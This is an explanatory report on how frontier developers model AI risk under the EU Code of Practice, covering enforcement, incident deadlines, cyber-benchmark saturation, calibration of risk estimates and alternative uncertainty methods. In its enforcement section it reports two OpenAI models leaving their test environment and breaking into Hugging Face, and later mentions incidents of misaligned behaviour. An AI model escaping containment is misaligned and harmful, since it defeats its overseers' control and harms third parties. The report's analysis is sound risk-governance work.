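The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going "beyond best practice". Best practice is what developers of these models accept as the best available. A signatory therefore can't meet the standard just by doing what its competitors do. But the Code doesn't name any risk modelling method that would meet this standard.

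*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there was no consensus in 2026 on what the state of the art is. One reason is that methods from nuclear power and aerospace assume engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for an AI model that people can use for almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues also attribute the lack of a stable consensus on managing risks from advanced AI to the pace of technological change.

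The candidates don't even produce the same kind of answer:

- SaferAI's scenario models estimate a distribution of yearly harm.
- The Berkeley networks estimate whether AI has crossed a threshold described in words.
- A third method, which adapts probabilistic risk assessment from older industries, sorts risks into bands and records the assumptions behind each one.

A developer could plausibly defend any of the three. It could also point out that SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers in its own models. Despite the lack of consensus, developers must keep a record of why they chose a particular state-of-the-art method and show it to the AI Office on request. A company that relied on a few verbal ratings would have to explain why it didn't use the published alternatives.

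The requirement could also become stricter without any change to the text. If researchers show that one method predicts the results of uplift studies much better than the others, developers will find it harder to argue that a weaker method is at the forefront.

### Who has signed

By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign the Code. Article 55 still applies to all of them if they offer a covered model in the EU.

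A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has many more signatories, more than 180 according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but signing it does not commit them to modelling systemic risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission had to wait a year before enforcing them. Xinhua reports that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule, although the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed rules for certain "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

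The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't name the companies.

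Incidents have shaped this early enforcement. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

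The Code gives signatories deadlines for reporting such events, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

These reports are lagging indicators, and the Code connects them to the risk assessment. A developer must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, or a serious incident or near miss undermines the case, the developer must update its report. Stating the conditions in advance is similar to writing down before release how many attacks to expect, although the developer could describe them in words rather than numbers.

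### What developers have disclosed

Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model, including test results, risk estimates and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. A company could therefore have given the AI Office a numerical risk estimate that the public has never seen.

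OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, described earlier, follows the Code's structure without setting a numerical tolerance. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work fits the Code. The capability ratings in Microsoft's framework would also suit a system of tiers.

GovAI finds that developers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The evaluations also tend to focus more on ordinary public release than on programmes that give trusted users special access. Those users may get a version with fewer safeguards, so a risk estimate for the public version could be too low for theirs.

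*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing rules whose key definitions developers partly control. It proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Developers would have to disclose these choices but could still make them as they liked. Disclosure would make it easier to see why two companies reached different conclusions, but it wouldn't determine which had accepted too much risk.

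### The Commission's own risk models

The AI Office's recent publications on the Code deal mostly with other parts of the process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who manages risk inside a company. The Office has also reported on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

It has, however, commissioned work on risk modelling. In the call for tenders, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (which shares the law's name), the European Commission asks contractors to hold workshops with the Office "producing a risk model, risk scenarios, as well as corresponding thresholds". The work is meant to help the Office monitor compliance and evaluate models. Five of the tender's six lots cover particular systemic risks.

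FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promises threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced AI models. SecureBio (2026), which is developing the biological tests, lists SaferAI and GovAI among the other members. The consultancy Capgemini leads the consortium working on cyberattacks, Woollacott (2026) reported in November in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

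These contracts could give the AI Office thresholds written independently of developers, which the Code doesn't provide. The Office could compare them with each company's tiers and ask why any tiers were higher. But the tender describes the thresholds as a guide for further evaluations, so a developer that exceeded one wouldn't automatically be breaking the law.

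## How well calibrated are the indicators?

Risk estimates are calibrated if events happen as often as the estimates imply. Suppose modellers use AI models' test scores to estimate that each of many attacks has a 30% chance of success. The estimates are calibrated if about 30% of those attacks succeed, but not if 10% or 60% do, even if the estimates were made carefully.

SaferAI acknowledges that it hasn't yet tested its risk models against incident data, so nobody knows how well calibrated they are.

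Calibration isn't enough to make an indicator useful. If half of all gangs succeed 10% of the time and the other half succeed 50% of the time, a modeller who gives every gang a 30% chance is well calibrated overall, but the estimates don't show which gangs are more likely to succeed.

### Why nobody can check the success rates yet

In SaferAI's ransomware model, a gang's chance of success per attempt is 6.4% without AI and 13.2% with an AI that saturates both Cybench and BountyBench. If the true rate were 13.2%, about 130 recorded attempts would usually be enough to rule out 6.4%. In the model, a single gang makes more attempts than that in a year.

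Nobody has such a record. Attackers publish little about their work, and mostly about their successes, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Victims can report only the attacks they detect. We can infer little about the success rate from successes alone, because 100 successful attacks could come from about 1,560 attempts at a 6.4% success rate or about 760 at 13.2%.

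An investigator would also have to know which AI the gang used. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. And the estimates assume attackers have full access to the AI and that defences stay the same, which is rarely true of real attacks.

The baseline is also getting harder to observe. As criminals build AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see, it will become difficult to find attacks that certainly didn't involve it. Controlled studies with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure uplift.

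### What calibration is not

Three other properties are easier to test than calibration, and it is easy to mistake them for it.

| Property | How to test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable scores | Test the same AI model again | Repeated runs agree well, but developers have found grading errors |
| Agreement among experts | Compare their estimates | Better on probabilities than on counts |
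| Response to evidence | Give estimators more information | Language models predict benchmark scores better with it |
| Calibration | Compare estimates with outcomes | No test yet for estimates of harm |

Estimates can be consistent, unanimous and responsive to evidence and still be badly calibrated. Suppose an AI model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark every time, and nine experts agree that a gang using the model has a 40% chance of success. When the model's score rises to 80%, they all raise their estimates to 50%. If only 15% of the gang's attempts then succeed, the experts' estimates were too high.

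Getting reliable scores takes some work. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected earlier Cybench results after discovering that its grading had marked some successful answers as failures. Errors like this make scores too low, which leads modellers to use the risk estimates for a weaker AI.

### How close AI has come to saturating the benchmarks

When SaferAI estimated the harm from an AI that saturates Cybench and BountyBench, no such AI existed. If one exists now, the estimates might be testable.

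AI models saturated Cybench very quickly. The table shows Anthropic's results for the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Cybench score | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 37 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 37 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 37 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic declared Cybench saturated with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months after SaferAI published its estimates. In April, Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks it attempted, succeeding in all ten trials of each. In July, Anthropic reported five cyber capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and did not include Cybench.

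Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that models are saturating evaluations within months, though designers expected the tests to stay difficult for years. Forecasts of AI's hacking ability have also been too low. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

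There is much less evidence on BountyBench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page has results for ten AI systems on 24 items, but 72% of the cells in its table are empty. These results are too sparse to establish whether the best models of 2026 have saturated the benchmark.

This gap matters a lot for SaferAI's prediction. In the ransomware model, an AI that saturates both benchmarks multiplies yearly harm by 5.3. The factors tied to Cybench multiply it by only 1.3, while those tied to BountyBench multiply it by 4.0. If BountyBench scores had no effect on harm until models saturated the benchmark, saturating Cybench alone would raise yearly harm from $104 million to about $139 million, while saturating both would raise it to $555 million.

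Today's best models probably do much better on BountyBench than the 12.5% that SaferAI used for late-2025 AI. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which also uses flaws in real software. But looking up the predicted harm in SaferAI's tables requires a BountyBench score.

### Equal scores, different abilities

Once models saturate a benchmark, those with nearly the same score can pose very different risks. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were only seven percentage points apart on Cybench. Yet when Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably.

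*ExploitBench* (2026) found a similar gap between Mythos Preview and public models. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Every model could reach the flawed code in at least 38 cases. Mythos Preview also ran code of its choosing in 18 cases. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 got past an earlier stage of the attack, and for only one flaw.

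SaferAI's estimators expected that an AI able to saturate the benchmarks would probably also be able to produce real-world exploits. If near-saturation of Cybench is the test, this prediction was good for Mythos Preview but poor for Opus 4.6. Being able to produce exploits also didn't mean that Mythos Preview could carry out every attack that requires them. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, which Anthropic's testers estimated would take an expert over ten hours, but failed in a simulated attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. Sabotaging an electricity company could require both kinds of attack.

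The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos has since completed all of the AI Security Institute's attack simulations. On SaferAI's Cybench scale, it would be at the same level as Mythos Preview, which is already at the top level.

### Did losses rise as predicted?

Yearly losses can't yet show how well calibrated the indicators are. The latest full-year FBI figures are for 2025, before Anthropic declared Cybench saturated. They are also a weak test of SaferAI's estimate for late-2025 AI, because criminals could have used AI at that level for only a few months of the year.

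The ransomware model makes a prediction that researchers could in principle check. Its most likely values imply about 128 successful attacks a year without AI and 584 with AI that saturates both benchmarks, counting only attacks that fit the model's narrow scenario. Even a database that recorded one attack in five would show an increase from about 26 to 117. To test the prediction with such a database, researchers would need to know how each gang got in and how skilled it was, and victims would have to keep reporting the same share of attacks.

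Even with good records, the real number of attacks could differ from the prediction for three reasons unrelated to how well the experts judged AI's effect.

First, the risk model assumes that every attacker has access to the AI, but Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to vetted partners. For models on general release with strong hacking skills, Anthropic planned to block clearly harmful requests and many that could serve either attack or defence. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI note that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, which would mean that similar abilities were more widely available. The results on V8 suggest that they were not, so the date when attackers gained access to this level of AI depends on the test used.

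Defences have also changed. Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Almost all of the model's successful Firefox exploits relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla has since fixed. Fixing a few flaws can therefore make a model less useful to attackers for a while. However, Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those two bugs from the test.

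Finally, criminals need time to adopt new tools. Suppose the ransomware model's estimate of $555 million is right under its own assumptions, but only 20% of gangs get useful access, and only for half the year. The expected harm is then the $104 million baseline plus a tenth of the $451 million that AI would add, or about $149 million. If better defences also stop a third of the attacks that would have succeeded, the expected harm falls to $99 million, slightly below the baseline, even though the estimate was correct.

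An estimate that was much too low might also match losses by luck if few criminals had access. A fair test would have to measure access and defences separately and put the real values into the model before comparing its output with losses.

SaferAI's wide ranges weaken the test further. Any average yearly harm between $30 million and $1.7 billion fits both the range for late-2025 AI and the range for AI that saturates the benchmarks. Testing all nine scenarios would help less than nine independent tests, because their estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Eight of the scenarios rely on the same language model, and all nine share the same assumptions about access and defences.

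### What happened to nuclear risk estimates

Nuclear power has a much longer record of such estimates. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes it as the first large-scale attempt to use fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Analysts estimate the probability of each branch and multiply the probabilities along each path, much as SaferAI does for the steps of an attack.

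The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked its methods, and in 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. But the group was confident that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

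Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had found that seemingly minor faults and human error contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had focused on. The accident followed that pattern, so the study's account of the sources of risk was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt.

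Later experience has not settled whether the total was right. The comparison below uses rounded figures for operating experience and counts only the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

| Record | Reactor-years | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 accident |
| World | About 20,000 | 1 | 3 accidents, 5 reactors |

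The study's estimate implies a 22% chance of at least one core melt in the US record, so one accident is weak evidence against it. That record alone is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per year.

The worldwide record of core melts looks worse for the study, but how much worse depends on whether one counts reactors or accidents. At the estimated rate, the chance of five or more melted cores would be only 0.4%. But a single tsunami led to all three core melts at Fukushima, and the chance of three or more accidents is 8%. The comparison is also limited because the study examined American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

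AI risk modellers have a harder task than nuclear engineers had. Engineers can test pumps and valves separately, and many reactors keep the same basic design for decades. AI models change within months, and attackers adapt to defences. The nuclear record still supports publishing early risk models so that others can criticise them, but given these differences, AI risk modellers can't expect experience to correct their total risk estimates soon.

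### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

The Lewis group's complaint about understated uncertainty applies to many other experts. In a long-running survey that Ben-David, Graham and Harvey reported on in 2013, company finance chiefs gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the next year's US stock market return. The ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

In a 1970s experiment, seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment on clay could rise before the ground gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. These misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than seven independent misses would be, because the engineers were all predicting the same embankment and a single surprise could make all seven wrong.

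Neither group was estimating cybercrime, and the IDEA protocol that SaferAI used is meant to reduce overconfidence. But language models' ranges were also too narrow in the only similar check of them, which used benchmark scores and is described earlier.

If cybersecurity experts were as overconfident as the finance chiefs, their ranges would have to be about 2.7 times as wide to be well calibrated, assuming errors follow a bell curve. For quantities such as the number of gangs, it makes sense to widen the range on a logarithmic scale, which would turn a stated 80% range of 10 to 40 into roughly 3 to 134.

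Researchers could detect overconfidence this severe with a short quiz. Suppose an expert gives 80% ranges for ten quantities whose true values the researchers know. A well-calibrated expert would have a 3% chance of giving five or fewer ranges that contain the true value, while someone as overconfident as the finance chiefs would have an 89% chance. The quiz should use questions about cybercrime, since a person's calibration can vary by subject.

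### Partial tests

AI risk modellers can't check their models of catastrophes that haven't happened against past events, as insurers can with flood models. The AI risk models are also meant to help prevent those catastrophes. The 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* didn't resolve this problem, but they identified some partial substitutes for checking against past events.

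One option is to check whether a model's conclusions are stable. If changing an input has little effect on the total, an error in that input matters less. Modellers can also check whether the most important factors stay the same when different people supply the estimates. The ransomware study's estimates allow a small version of this check.

For AI that can solve the hardest selected tasks, the human experts and all three language models estimated that new gangs would contribute more to the increase in attacks than extra attempts by each gang. They agreed on this even though the highest estimate of total attacks is 36 times the lowest. The model could therefore give some guidance to a government deciding whether to focus on keeping new criminals out or slowing existing ones down, but not to a company comparing the total with a limit. Even the agreement on ranking may be misleading, because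 all the estimators started from the same baseline and task descriptions.

Another substitute is to test one part of a risk model at a time. Researchers could run an uplift study of a single attack step and compare the result with the estimate for that step before adding the estimate to the model. Smaller effects would need larger studies. SaferAI's estimators expected AI that saturates the benchmarks to raise the chance of initial access from 60% to 77%. A study would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For lateral movement, where the expected rise is from 65% to 71%, it would need about 940 in each group.

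Such a study can only test AI that already exists, and it cannot cover some attackers. The SaferAI researchers point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of top state units spying on weapons manufacturers.

The workshop also favoured building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Weather forecasters do this and give more weight to models that have predicted well, but AI risk modellers have no record of outcomes for setting those weights. They can still learn which assumptions matter most from where the models disagree, but agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share the same mistakes.

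The amount of validation a risk model needs depends on its use. A lower estimate may be good enough for choosing which attacks to defend against first. Setting a safety threshold requires an upper estimate, and many current methods may provide only a lower one because they cover few scenarios.

Modellers could at least list their assumptions and the evidence for each, so that they know what to revise when something changes. Most participants thought that risk models should be updated when important new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. Under that rule, SaferAI's models would have been due for an update as soon as Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench.

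### Coarser estimates

If precise probabilities can't be justified, modellers can use broad bands. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* summarises a 2025 method by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts nuclear-style risk assessment to AI. Wisakanto also co-authored the summary.

Assessors using the method examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can access or control, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider harm from the system's incompetence as well as from its skill. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, and work backwards from potential harms to the features that would enable them. Finally, they assign risk levels in bands and record their assumptions and uncertainty.

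Bands are easier to get right than exact figures. An expert who can't tell a 3% risk from a 6% risk may still be confident that it is between 1% and 10%. But a band is only useful for a decision if the company's limit falls outside it. With a limit of 5%, a risk of "1% to 10%" could be acceptable or twice the limit. Combining risks widens the band. If two independent risks are each in that band, the probability that at least one occurs could be from 2% to 19%.

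A band can also hide why a rating changed. For its Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. From the ratings alone, a reader couldn't tell whether Anthropic had found evidence of more danger or had become less sure of its earlier evidence.

### Separating ignorance from probability

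*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to report these two things separately. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

You can give three reasonable answers about the next roll:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. Only one face definitely has one, so it is 1/6, or 17%.
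- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Only two faces are definitely blank, so it is 4/6, or 67%.
- **Probability**, estimated from the three faces you have seen, is 1/3, or 33%.

The gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance. It shrinks as you see more faces, and once you have seen all six, the three numbers are the same.

For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is then *C*, plausibility is 1 − *N*, and probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*). Two experts can give the same probability and mean very different things by it:

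| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe | 25% | 0.1% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 75% | 0.3% |
| Ignorance | 0% | 99.6% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |

Expert A claims to know a great deal, while Expert B has almost no evidence either way. More research could change B's answer completely but shouldn't change A's.

Lohn also shows that the right way to combine experts' answers depends on whether they have separate evidence. In one example, two experts are 4.5% and 6% certain of a catastrophe, and each is 70% ignorant. If their evidence is independent, the standard Dempster's rule reduces their combined ignorance to about 50%. If they have read the same material, logarithmic pooling leaves it at 70%. SaferAI's experts worked largely from the same briefing, so logarithmic pooling would suit them better.

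This approach is more useful for unprecedented catastrophes than for ordinary cybercrime. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough to provide statistics, so probabilities often work well for them. The new numbers are mainly meant to communicate risk better rather than measure it more accurately. Lohn concedes that they may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them, and that different rules for combining them can give strange or conflicting results.

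The approach also would not make calibration easier to test. In the simplest case, where belief and plausibility are lower and upper bounds on the probability, the star would be consistent with any long-run frequency between 17% and 67%, and Expert B's answer with almost any frequency.

A company with a risk tolerance would also have to decide which number the limit applies to. If the limit were 1%, expert B's belief of 0.1% would meet it, while the probability of 25% and the plausibility of 99.7% would exceed it. Using belief would reward a company for not looking for evidence of danger, and using plausibility would rule out almost anything new. The company should choose before it sees the estimates, for the same reason it should set the limit in advance.
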